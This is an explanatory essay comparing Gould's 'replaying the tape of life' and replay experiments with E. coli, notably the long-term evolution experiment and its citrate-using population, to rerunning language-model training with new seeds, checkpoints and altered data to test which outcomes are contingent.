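# Replaying the tape of life and rerunning training as tests of contingency

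## Gould's question and three ways to rerun a history

"Replaying the tape of life" is a thought experiment about how much of the living world had to turn out as it did. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed it in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the Burgess Shale, a rock formation in the Canadian Rockies that preserves sea animals from about 505 million years ago. Gould asked whether anything like the present world would emerge if we could wind evolution back to those seas and let it run again. Biologists have since run small versions of the experiment with bacteria and other microbes. Machine-learning researchers can do something similar with a language model by repeating its training, restarting it from a saved point, or running it again on altered data.

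A replay reruns an evolving population or a training process from a known earlier state to distinguish contingent outcomes from convergent ones. A contingent outcome depends on particular earlier events that could have gone differently, so it often fails to recur in a replay. A convergent outcome recurs in most replays, or arises from different starting histories under the same selection or training pressure. In a language model, the outcomes of most interest are dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whatever their internal cause.

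### Gould's lottery and Conway Morris's reply

Gould asked why only a few of the basic body designs in the Burgess seas left descendants. In his reading of the fossils, those seas held a greater range of designs than exists today. He saw little evidence that the survivors were better built and thought the process looked more like a lottery. Suppose that ten designs out of a hundred survive. If superior anatomy decides which ones, every replay gives the same ten, whereas luck could pick any of more than 17 trillion possible sets of ten each time. The actual survivors included *Pikaia*, which Gould took to be the first known member of the chordates, the group to which all vertebrates belong. If *Pikaia* had died out, there might be no fish, birds or humans.

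Gould wrote of a million replays, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again." He also wrote, "The bad news is that we can't possibly perform the experiment." The biologists Zachary Blount, Richard Lenski and Jonathan Losos quote that line in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), but report that people now routinely perform the experiment on a small scale.

The best-known opponent of Gould's view is Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had described Burgess animals. He did not oppose it at first. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) cites a 1985 paper in which Conway Morris imagined turning the clock back and getting relatives of the Burgess animal *Wiwaxia* instead of molluscs. Conway Morris later came to think that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

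His evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar features. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, collects cases at every scale. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropod dinosaurs. The reptile *Shuvosaurus* resembles a dinosaur so closely that palaeontologists first took it for one. Some bacteria build tiny protein compartments whose shells look very much like the coats of viruses. If lineages with different pasts repeatedly evolve the same solutions, then perhaps few solutions are possible, and the accidents along the way make little difference to where a lineage ends up.

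This argument lacks a denominator. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora and once each in two other groups of mammals, but Blount and colleagues ask how many lineages faced the same conditions and never evolved them. That number is usually unknown. One could also list forms that evolved only once (elephants, chameleons, the platypus, hominins), but the two lists together still wouldn't give a rate. A replay experiment supplies the denominator because the researcher decides how many populations have the chance to evolve the trait.

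I suspect that part of the dispute is about how coarsely to describe an outcome, which laboratory experiments have not resolved. When one of twelve bacterial populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, Conway Morris accepted that the contingency was real but called it "of only parochial relevance", since most other microbes can already use citrate. That is a fair reply if the outcome is "some microbe eats citrate", but not if it is "this population eats citrate". Gould was asking about *Homo sapiens*, and Conway Morris about bird-like and dinosaur-like things, and a particular species could be contingent even if its general type is convergent. Anyone who reruns a model's training must also choose how coarsely to describe the outcome, because the exact wording of an answer may change in every run while the tendency to refuse a request returns in all of them.

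### Two experiments under one name

Gould described two versions of his experiment, so anyone who wants to run it has to decide which he meant. In some passages, he lets the tape run again "from an identical starting point". In others, he says that if you "[a]lter any early event, ever so slightly", evolution takes a different channel. Beatty distinguished the two. In the identical replay, we return the same ancestors to the same environment and see whether the same things happen. In the altered replay, we change something small at the start and see how far the change spreads.

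Readers disagree about which version Gould favoured. Blount and colleagues think his wording leans towards the altered one. Beatty defends the identical one in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*. Gould's description of his "key experiment" gives him good support, since it begins with the Burgess animals intact and puts them through an independent round of extinction, which requires no alteration. Beatty's deeper objection is that the altered replay can obscure the question. If we rewind the tape and remove *Pikaia* by hand, we may learn that vertebrates depended on it, but not whether it survived by luck.

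Each version goes with its own sense of "contingency". In the unpredictability sense, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, while in the causal-dependence sense, different starting points lead to different outcomes. Either can hold without the other. A coin tossed twice from the same hand may land differently, yet neither result depends on how earlier tosses fell. A deterministic machine can give very different outputs for slightly different inputs and still repeat itself exactly when the input is the same. Beatty's example of something contingent in neither sense is a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip and carries no trace of where it began. Whales, unlike the marble, do carry traces of their past. They have lost their legs, as a swimming animal might, but they still have rudimentary pelvises from four-legged ancestors.

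Beatty also combines the two senses, so that the earlier states were necessary for the outcome (or nearly so) but not sufficient. *Replaying Evolution* (2017), an essay in American Scientist, quotes a shorter version from him, that history matters when the future depends on "a particular past that was not bound to happen, but did".

The philosopher Eric Desjardins put this in terms of probability. Marc Ereshefsky and Derek Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, set out his three conditions. There must be several possible past states and several possible outcomes, and the probability of a given outcome must change with the past state that actually occurred. They give a small example. A history starts at A, may pass to B1, and from B1 may pass to C1. If each step has probability 0.5, then

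P(C1) = P(B1 given A) × P(C1 given B1) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the probability of the first step drops to 0.2, the probability of C1 falls to 0.1, even though the second step is unchanged. If the replay starts from B1, the probability of C1 is 0.5. The rate at which an outcome recurs therefore depends on where the replay starts, so reporting either one alone is not very informative.

Desjardins distinguishes sensitivity to initial conditions from path dependence, in which the result depends on the order and details of events along the way. Ereshefsky (2014) illustrates the difference in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*. A man's chance of dying from radiation exposure depends largely on an initial condition, the dose he received. The chance that a bacterial population evolves a new trait may depend on which mutations it acquired and in what order, even if it began as an exact copy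 of its neighbours. Blount and colleagues consider Gould's two notions "just facets of the same thing", because a path-dependent system responds both to differences at the start and to those that arise later by chance.

Under Desjardins's conditions, a contingent outcome need not be improbable. Ereshefsky and Turner make this point against Beatty, who ties historical narrative to unpredictable events. An early accident may have made an outcome nearly certain by the time we look. So even if reruns from a late starting point often reach the same outcome, that is poor evidence that it was inevitable from the start.

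In bacteria the usual mechanism is epistasis, meaning that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are already present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (Karkare, Lai and colleagues, 2021) describes 24 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had evolved for 8,000 generations in environments containing lactose. In 16 of them, a mutation that disables a particular repressor gene had become common or universal. The other eight had no detectable trace of it, even though the mutation arises often and gave the ancestor a large advantage. Simulations showed that unlucky timing could not explain so many absences. When the researchers inserted the mutation into bacteria from those eight populations, it lowered their fitness, or rate of success in competition, by 7 per cent on average. Earlier mutations had already provided the same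 benefit, a quicker resumption of growth after each transfer to fresh medium, in a different way. All the populations converged on about the same fitness, but whether the repressor mutation spread was contingent on which mutations came before it.

### How training makes a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, which number in the billions or more. Before training, most of the weights are small random numbers and the predictions are useless. A training run is one execution of the process that turns those starting weights into the final ones.

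Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pretraining. The program draws a batch of text from a huge collection, in shuffled order, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A number called the loss records how badly it did. For one token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Calculus then gives the gradient, which states for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. In the simplest case the update is

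new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient,

where the learning rate sets the size of the step. The program then takes the next batch and does the same again, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times. Since every step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind, the order of the data can leave a mark on the result.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into something like an assistant. Developers often begin post-training by collecting good replies to many requests and training the model to predict them. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader may be a second model trained on human preferences, or a simple check such as whether a program runs. In reinforcement learning, the model's current behavior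 affects its later training, because the model can be rewarded only for attempts it makes. In ordinary pretraining, the next batch of text doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. Bacteria can also affect their own later evolution, as when a mutation changes the chemistry of their flask and therefore the conditions for later mutations.

Training involves chance in the starting weights, the order of the data and the sampling of the model's attempts. But a computer produces these "random" numbers by a fixed rule from an initial number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Except for rounding errors in the hardware, a run repeated with the same code, data and seed gives the same model.

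Beatty was suspicious of the altered replay because the small initial change has to come from nowhere, like a miracle. In training, a researcher makes that change by typing a different seed. Strictly speaking, retraining with a new seed is therefore always an altered replay of a deterministic process, used in place of an identical replay of a process with chance in it. I don't think the substitution does any harm. Ereshefsky and Turner note that a fair coin has a probability of 0.5 even if physics determines each toss, and a seed can be treated the same way, provided nobody picks it for the result it gives.

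Researchers also save the state of a run at intervals. Such a saved state is a checkpoint, and for an exact restart it must hold more than the weights:

- the state of the optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into steps. Adam, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, and without them the first steps after the restart come out differently;
- the state of the scheduler, which says how far the run has got through its planned changes of learning rate;
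- the current state of every random-number generator, since the original seed alone would start the sequence from its beginning;
- the position in the data, including the shuffled order, so that the run neither repeats text nor skips it.

Public model releases usually contain only the weights, so an outsider can train the model further but cannot resume the developer's run where it left off.

### The three designs and their counterparts in training

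Blount and colleagues divide laboratory replays into three designs. Each has a fairly close counterpart in training.

| Design | With microbes | With language models | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel replay | Identical populations evolve side by side under the same conditions | Retrain several times, with a new seed each time | How often does the outcome arise from this start? |
| Analytic replay | Restart one population from frozen samples of different dates | Fork several continuations from each of several checkpoints of one run | When did the outcome become likely? |
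| Historical difference experiment | Populations with different pasts evolve in one new environment | Give differently pretrained models the same post-training | Does the new pressure override the earlier history? |

Parallel replay is the most common design. Of 51 studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, 35 used it, 14 used some form of historical difference experiment, and 5 involved an analytic replay (a few used more than one design). The standard example is the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), twelve populations of *E. coli* that Lenski founded from a single clone in 1988. Rerunning training with a new seed for everything also changes the starting weights, so the runs do not share a starting point as cloned bacteria do. For a strict parallel replay, a researcher can keep the starting weights and change only the order of the data. A researcher can also start each run from the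 same finished pretrained model and repeat only the post-training.

An analytic replay needs an archive of earlier states. Lenski's laboratory freezes a sample of every population about every 500 generations, and the bacteria revive when thawed. If an outcome almost never recurs in replays from early samples but often recurs in replays from later ones, something that happened in between made it more likely. Biologists call this potentiation. Saved checkpoints serve the same purpose in training. Thawed populations diverge on their own because new mutations arise, but an exact restart from a complete checkpoint reproduces the original run, so the researcher has to change the random-number state or the order of the remaining data to get forks that can differ.

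The historical difference experiment has two phases. Lineages first diverge, and then they all face the same conditions. In the first phase, researchers may keep identical copies in the same environment and let chance produce the differences, as when models are pretrained on the same text with different random seeds. They may also deliberately use different environments, as when a laboratory pretrains models on different collections of text. Or they may take organisms from the wild, whose earlier evolution serves as the first phase. Models from different companies are like the wild organisms. Their histories differ in so many ways that, if they respond differently to the same post-training, nobody can tell which difference was responsible.

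All three designs look for the effects of a history as a whole, while data ablation tests the effect of one event in it. The researcher removes or replaces some of the training data, retrains, and compares the result with a model trained on the full set. This is Gould's altered replay with the alteration chosen in advance, and it tests whether that data affected the outcome. A single pair of runs is rarely enough, because two runs on the same data would also differ if their seeds did. The effect of the changed data has to be distinguishable from that variation.

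### Where the comparison breaks

Evolution works on a population in which many variants exist at once. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, and natural selection favours the variants that leave more offspring. Training normally updates a single model, changing all its weights together in a direction of improvement given by the gradient.

Chance plays different roles in bacterial evolution and in training. A bacterial population may wait tens of thousands of generations for a rare mutation, and even a useful mutation can vanish by genetic drift, the random fluctuation of gene frequencies, if none of its few carriers are transferred to the next flask. In training, chance mostly takes the form of noise in the direction of each step, because a batch is only a sample of the data. A change that would reduce the loss right away does not have to arise by accident first. Potentiation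 may also work differently. In bacteria, a mutation with no present benefit can spread by chance and turn out to matter later. A weight that does not affect the loss has a gradient of zero, though it may still change for other reasons, such as the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step.

Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to selection. The model produces many attempts, and the better ones influence training more. A behaviour that never appears among the attempts cannot earn a reward, so a run can miss it by chance. But the competition is between answers, and there is still only one model to update.

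The experiments also have different starting points. Lenski's ancestral clone was already a working bacterium with billions of years of evolution behind it, so the LTEE replays only a recent stretch of the tape. Retraining a model from random weights is more radical in one way, because it goes back to the very beginning. But every run with a new seed reads the same text, which is full of human history. If all the runs end with the same disposition, that disposition does not depend on the seed, though it may still depend entirely on the data.

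Biologists often picture evolution as a climb on an adaptive landscape, where height stands for fitness. Selection eventually brings every population to the same place on a landscape with a single smooth peak, but populations can end up on different peaks of a rugged one. Machine-learning researchers draw a similar picture upside down, with the loss as height and training as a descent. Blount and colleagues warn that even within biology, explanations based on adaptive landscapes can be circular, since most of what biologists know about the landscapes comes from the same experiments they are supposed to explain. Biologists' experimental designs carry over to training well enough, but researchers have to measure the rates of repetition again for models.

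## Running the whole history again from the start

In a parallel replay, where identical copies run side by side under the same conditions, researchers should choose the outcome in advance, because anyone who measures enough traits will find a coincidence. If a trait is as likely to drift up as down, the probability that it moves the same way in twelve out of twelve populations is 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 2,000. But a researcher who measures 200 independent traits of this kind has nearly a 1 in 10 chance of finding at least one that does.

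Saving the state of every copy along the way also helps, since later researchers may want to measure something that nobody could measure at the start. Lenski began freezing bacteria in 1988, and his group published its first analysis of their whole genomes in 2009, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. The frozen samples also served as a backup when the pandemic stopped the experiment for six months in 2020.

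### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Every day, someone in the LTEE laboratory transfers 1 per cent of each of the twelve cultures to fresh medium. The medium's main food, glucose, runs out before the next transfer. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold each day, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings. That makes roughly 2,400 generations a year, so the samples frozen every 500 generations are about 75 days apart.

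Jeffrey Barrick, a former member of Lenski's group, took over the experiment in 2022 and moved it to Texas. It returned to Michigan State University in September 2025 at 82,000 generations, and the laboratory froze the 82,500-generation samples that November, as Barrick reported in *Return of the coli* (2025). If the transfers continue without interruption, the experiment will reach about 85,000 generations by the end of 2026.

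The founders were not quite identical. Six populations descend from a strain that cannot use the sugar arabinose, and six from a near copy in which a single mutation restored that ability. The mutation makes no difference to fitness in the flasks, but it changes the colour of colonies on an indicator plate from red to white. Researchers can therefore mix evolved bacteria with an ancestor of the other colour and count each type before and after a day's growth. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes this kind of competition, which starts with the two types in equal proportions. The LTEE's usual measure of relative fitness is

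ln(final number ÷ initial number, evolved type) ÷ ln(final number ÷ initial number, ancestor).

If the evolved type multiplies 150-fold while the ancestor multiplies 50-fold, the relative fitness is 5.01 ÷ 3.91, or about 1.28.

All twelve populations have evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells than the ancestor. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), their DNA also coils differently, and they start growing as soon as they reach fresh medium, whereas the ancestor took about an hour. Fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, along a curve that rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

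The populations look less alike in their DNA. Mutations have often hit the same genes, but Blount and colleagues note that they rarely changed the same nucleotide, or DNA letter. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, so the number of mutations differs greatly between populations. Small differences in fitness have also persisted, which may mean that the populations are evolving toward different fitness peaks.

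The populations differ much more when researchers test them in other environments, such as on a different food. Selection in the flasks directly favours growth only on glucose. A mutation that helps with glucose can also improve or damage the use of another sugar, but that side effect makes no difference until someone changes the food. The most famous divergence, the evolution of citrate use in one population, did however happen in the usual medium.

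Exact repeats are unusual, as a recent event shows. In 2024, Alexa Morton, who managed the daily transfers in Barrick's laboratory, found that a population with white colonies had begun to produce red ones too. She suspected contamination from another flask, but sequencing ruled it out. A mutation had changed the nucleotide that distinguished the two founding strains back to the one in the red strain. Nobody had seen such an exact reversal in more than 30 years of the experiment. The mutation is neutral in the flasks, so it probably spread because it arose in a cell that also carried a beneficial mutation. This population also has a high mutation rate, which makes the coincidence somewhat less surprising.

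### Other microbes, and some exact repeats

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species, including viruses, bacteria and multicellular organisms. They chose the studies for their variety and judged them too different for a formal meta-analysis, so they don't give an overall rate of repetition. In these studies, populations that start out identical usually respond to the same conditions in broadly similar ways, but they diverge more in individual traits than in fitness, and most in their genes. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* describes a similar pattern in budding yeast, where fitness gains follow a predictable course and the same genes or biochemical pathways often change, but the exact mutations are usually unpredictable.

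There are exceptions. In one surveyed experiment, five populations of algae evolved under raised carbon dioxide and ended up with two very different responses. In a few others, the same genes mutated but the resulting traits varied. Blount and colleagues also note that sequencing a genome is now cheap while measuring traits is slow and expensive, so most studies have examined only a few traits in a few environments. These studies may therefore have missed some of the divergence.

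One reason fitness repeats more reliably than DNA is that many different sequences can do the same job. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied three proteins that control genes by binding to short stretches of nearby DNA. For each protein, they measured how strongly 30,000 different stretches regulated a gene that makes cells glow. Each resulting landscape had thousands of peaks, most of them low, but evolution from a single starting sequence could reach many different high ones. Two populations could therefore evolve equally strong control of a gene with different DNA.

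If there are few good solutions, even the details can repeat. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, followed five populations that had received no new food since 2015 and survived by recycling their dead, and sequenced 637 clones from the first six years. Among clones with normal mutation rates, about 88.5 per cent of mutations fell in places that had mutated in at least two populations, and those places make up only 5.7 per cent of the genome. More than 90 per cent of all the clones had a mutation in one of two genes for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and often it was exactly the same mutation. One of these mutations appeared early in all five populations but was no longer detectable in any of them by day 127.

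Zion and colleagues also found signs of historical dependence in the same data. About a third of the repeatedly mutated places tended to mutate in the same lineages as another of those places. In most of the pairs they considered reliable, the same place always mutated first. So a mutation can depend on an earlier one and still occur in most replays, provided the earlier one does too.

Evolution repeated itself in even finer detail in φX174, a virus that infects bacteria. In *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, Regoes (2026) reports on four populations over 412 generations. Several full-length genomes evolved independently in more than one population, more often than simulations without selection could explain. But the overall mix of genomes differed considerably between populations. The virus may have fewer ways to adapt than *E. coli* because its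 genome has only about 5,400 nucleotides, compared with more than four million.

### Retraining with new seeds

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most published replays of pretraining involve small models or only a few runs. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) report one of the larger sets of runs, in which they trained ten models with 7 billion weights each on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed for the starting weights. The table gives the models' final scores on five standard tests. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical run lay from the average.

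| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 |

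The scores are highly repeatable. The two largest spreads are on the tests with the fewest questions, and a two-point difference on COPA is two questions. Part of the variation also comes from marking each answer as right or wrong. When the researchers used the probabilities that the models gave to answers instead, scores varied less between seeds, relative to the average score, on every test they compared.

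The MMLU result is repeatable for a different reason: none of the ten models could yet do the test in its standard form, so they all scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the written-out answers instead of asking for a letter, the average rose to 37.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A larger model they trained for longer jumped above chance on the standard form after about 800 billion tokens. A researcher who stopped all ten runs at 210 billion tokens and looked only at the standard form might have concluded that this kind of training never produces the ability.

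Models with similar scores can also give different answers. Two models that each get 70 per cent of the questions right may both be right on as few as 40 per cent of them. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement directly. They added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Their seeds changed both the starting weights and the shuffling of the data into batches. Accuracy was consistent within each size, apart from two of the 410-million-weight runs, whose loss had spiked during training.

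To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Between seeds, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. The models' accuracy therefore repeats more reliably than the particular answers that produce it, a little like fitness in the LTEE.

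Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the differences through training. They took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) × ln[p(s) ÷ q(s)],

where p and q are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all possible next tokens s. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If only two tokens were possible, and one model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gave 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.23.

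Averaged over a sample of text, the divergence went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models hardly changed. They all gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they were already fairly similar.
2. From step 16 to about step 256, they became much more alike. They were learning how common each word is, which is the same for every seed.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they moved apart sharply as they began to use the preceding words, each in a somewhat different way.
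4. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest ones hardly did, and ended about as far apart as they had begun.

The loss fell throughout the four phases, so in the third phase the models got better at predicting text while becoming less alike. The fourth phase began around the time the models became better at using earlier parts of a long text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the mechanism behind this ability may also stabilise training, but the timing alone can't establish that.

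By the end of training, the models agreed well about frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of", but less well about nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than they had started. A likely reason is that common words contribute to the loss far more often, so training corrects mistakes about them more often. Training puts little pressure on rare words, which makes them similar to the LTEE's untested foods.

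Larger models might agree even more closely, but these results don't show whether they would. The largest model in the comparison had 410 million weights, which is small by current standards, and the text sample contained only 4,662 tokens of English. One of the five runs at that size was also one of the two with a loss spike, and including it probably made the largest models look less alike.

### What training acts on, and what it leaves free

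In both bacteria and models, repeatability is highest for what selection or training acts on directly. It tends to be lower for the underlying details, such as particular mutations or answers, because different details can produce the same overall result. It also tends to be lower for properties that the process barely affects, such as growth on a different food. These can include a model's dispositions, if its training data does little to shape them either way.

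Gender bias in language models may also depend on the pretraining seed. Measures of it varied widely between seeds in PolyPythias, though van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation to small or poorly made tests rather than to real differences in bias. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), an earlier study of copies of the language model BERT pretrained with different seeds, suggests that poor tests aren't always the whole explanation. The researchers trained each copy several times to work out whom a pronoun refers to, then measured how closely its choices followed the gender ratios of different occupations. The averages for the pretraining seeds had a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice what the researchers would have expected if pretraining made no difference. One seed still stood out when they repeated the later training 25 more times. The test was the same for every copy, so its flaws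 alone cannot easily explain why that seed stood out.

A change in training can have a repeatable effect on one measure and not on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models with 3 billion weights that first trained on artificial strings of symbols and then on ordinary data. Across three seeds, the artificial data improved the average score on a range of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. Someone who trained only one pair of models could have concluded that the artificial data helped with grammar or that it hurt. Similarly, a stable average score gives little evidence about a narrower behaviour, such as whether a model admits that it has failed at a task.

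A study of models that reason in Greek found nearly the reverse of the pattern so far, in which a headline score repeats and everything else varies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) took a finished model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it further on about 59,000 problems with reasoning written out in Greek. They did this three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of some added weights and the order of the data.

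Accuracy on Greek test questions was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent in the three runs. The weakest run did especially badly on logic, and 41 per cent of its answers lacked the final line the prompt required, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two. But in all three runs, the typical reasoning was entirely in Greek. The original model had not reasoned in Greek on any of 1,000 Greek questions.

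This fits the pattern because the training targeted the language of the model's reasoning more directly than its accuracy. Every reasoning example rewarded the model for predicting Greek. The original model already scored 77.2 per cent, and none of the 15 versions trained in the wider project did better. The extra training could easily reduce accuracy but was unlikely to improve it, and the size of the reduction varied from run to run. However, this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and it rests on three runs of one model, only one of which scored low.

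Kirouane and Petrocheilos also acknowledge that the share of Greek had little room to vary because it was already at its maximum. They consider the length of the reasoning better evidence of stability, since it had no such limit and was 132, 148 and 152 words across the seeds. As a percentage, though, that range is slightly wider than the one for accuracy. The range is better compared with the change that training caused. The original model typically used about 1,010 words, so a difference of 20 words between seeds is trivial next to a reduction of more than 850. For accuracy, the difference between seeds was larger than any effect of data or training method that the researchers had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions.

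All three runs also started from the same pretrained model, so they can't show whether the result depended on that model's history. But the researchers also trained another version of the Qwen model, and models from OpenAI and NVIDIA, on a related mixture of Greek and English data. These models reasoned in Greek on 97.4 to 98.1 per cent of the Greek questions, so the tendency does not seem to depend on one company's pretraining.

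## Restarting from a saved point

When an outcome appears in one run out of twelve, repeating the whole experiment will mostly confirm that it is rare. It won't reveal whether the successful run got lucky at the last moment or had been likely to succeed for a long time. An analytic replay can do that, because it restarts a single history from several saved points. It has four steps:

1. Choose saved points on both sides of the suspected turning point, all of them without the outcome.
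2. Restart many copies from each point under the original conditions.
3. Count how often the outcome returns from each point.
4. Where the rate changes between neighbouring points, look for the event that changed it.

Suppose an outcome returns in 2 of 50 copies restarted from step 1,000, 3 of 50 from step 2,000 and 40 of 50 from step 3,000. Something between steps 2,000 and 3,000 probably made the outcome likely, and restarting copies from steps in between could narrow the interval. A slow rise across all the points would suggest many small causes instead. The starting points must lack the outcome because a copy that already has it will usually keep it.

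### The flask that turned cloudy

The best-known analytic replay concerns the one LTEE population that evolved the ability to feed on citrate. Through an accident of history, the LTEE's medium contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace the citrate to a 1950 recipe for a method of isolating mutants, where the citrate made penicillin more lethal. Later laboratories used the recipe for other purposes and left the citrate in. *E. coli* can break citrate down inside the cell, but it normally cannot bring citrate in when oxygen is present.

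Shortly after generation 33,000, one of the twelve cultures became much cloudier than usual. In a 2008 paper reprinted in Blount's *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), Blount, Chris Borland and Lenski ruled out contamination by other bacteria that eat citrate, which had got into the flasks before. The cells had the genetic markers of the founding strain, along with mutations that distinguished this population from the other eleven.

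Judging by the frozen samples, citrate users first appeared between generations 31,000 and 31,500. They made up 19 per cent of the population at generation 32,500, but only about 1 per cent at 33,000. They still used citrate so poorly that competitors with better growth on glucose had probably almost displaced them. Then a further improvement let them use citrate well, and the population grew several-fold.

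Citrate use took a long time to evolve and did so in only one population. Yet each population had already gone through billions of mutations, far more than the number of possible single-letter changes in its genome, so an ordinary one-step mutation should have occurred many times in every flask. Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations. Citrate use might require one extremely rare mutation, such as a particular rearrangement of the chromosome, in which case replays should be equally unlikely to produce it whether they start from early or late samples. Or it might depend on earlier mutations in that population, in which case bacteria from later samples should evolve it more often.

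They tested these predictions in three replay experiments, all with clones that could not yet use citrate. In one experiment, they kept 72 populations in flasks under the usual LTEE conditions for about 3,700 generations, or roughly a year and a half. In the other two, they spread bacteria on plates where citrate was the only carbon source. The smaller plate experiment used 340 plates and lasted 59 days. The larger one used 2,800 cultures, with about 40 trillion cells in total, and lasted 45 days. The table gives the number of replays in which citrate use evolved.

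| Date of the starting bacteria | Flasks | Smaller plate experiment | Larger plate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to generation 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| Generations 20,000 to 29,000 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 120 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Generations 30,000 to 32,500 | 4 of 36 | 5 of 180 | 4 of 1,000 |

To test whether the pattern could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the successes at random among the replays a million times and counted how often they came from bacteria saved at least as late, on average, as in the actual results. The probabilities were 0.0085 for the flasks, 0.0007 for the smaller plate experiment and 0.08 for the larger one. The combined probability was less than 0.0001.

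The largest experiment therefore gives the weakest evidence for a rising rate. If its eight successes had been equally likely to come from any of the 2,800 cultures, the probability that none came from the 800 earliest would be (2,000 ÷ 2,800)⁸, or about 7 per cent. Its successes also came as often from generations 20,000 to 29,000 as from later ones. The case for a rising rate depends more on the other two experiments, in which every success came from generation 30,500 or later.

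The population's history had raised the rate at which citrate use evolved, but only from undetectable to low. Even bacteria from the latest saved samples failed to evolve it in most flasks. The plates also provided evidence of a possible reason. One had 137 citrate-using colonies, which suggests that a mutation had occurred while the culture was still growing, before the researchers spread it on the plate. Yet no colonies appeared for at least eight days, whereas established citrate users formed visible colonies in two or three. The researchers concluded that the change took two mutations, and that the second occurred on the plate.

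### What the earlier mutations did

By generation 20,000, the population had split into three lineages that coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. Leon and colleagues point out that clones from all three evolved citrate use in the replays, but a higher proportion did so in the lineage where it had originally evolved. This suggests that all three lineages shared one enabling change and that this lineage also had a second. Successes were so rare that more replays could hardly have identified these changes, so researchers had to sequence and alter the bacteria.

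Sequencing identified the mutation that first let the cells use citrate. The mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a copy of the gene *citT* next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The gene makes a transporter that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for succinate and similar compounds, so the cell loses some useful molecules as it takes in citrate. A later mutation turned on *dctA*, whose protein brings the lost molecules back. After that, the cells could use all the citrate in the flask each day.

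*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) reports that those two mutations are enough for full citrate use in reconstructed strains. The enabling mutations therefore affected whether the population could evolve the machinery for using citrate by steps that selection would preserve, but were not part of that machinery.

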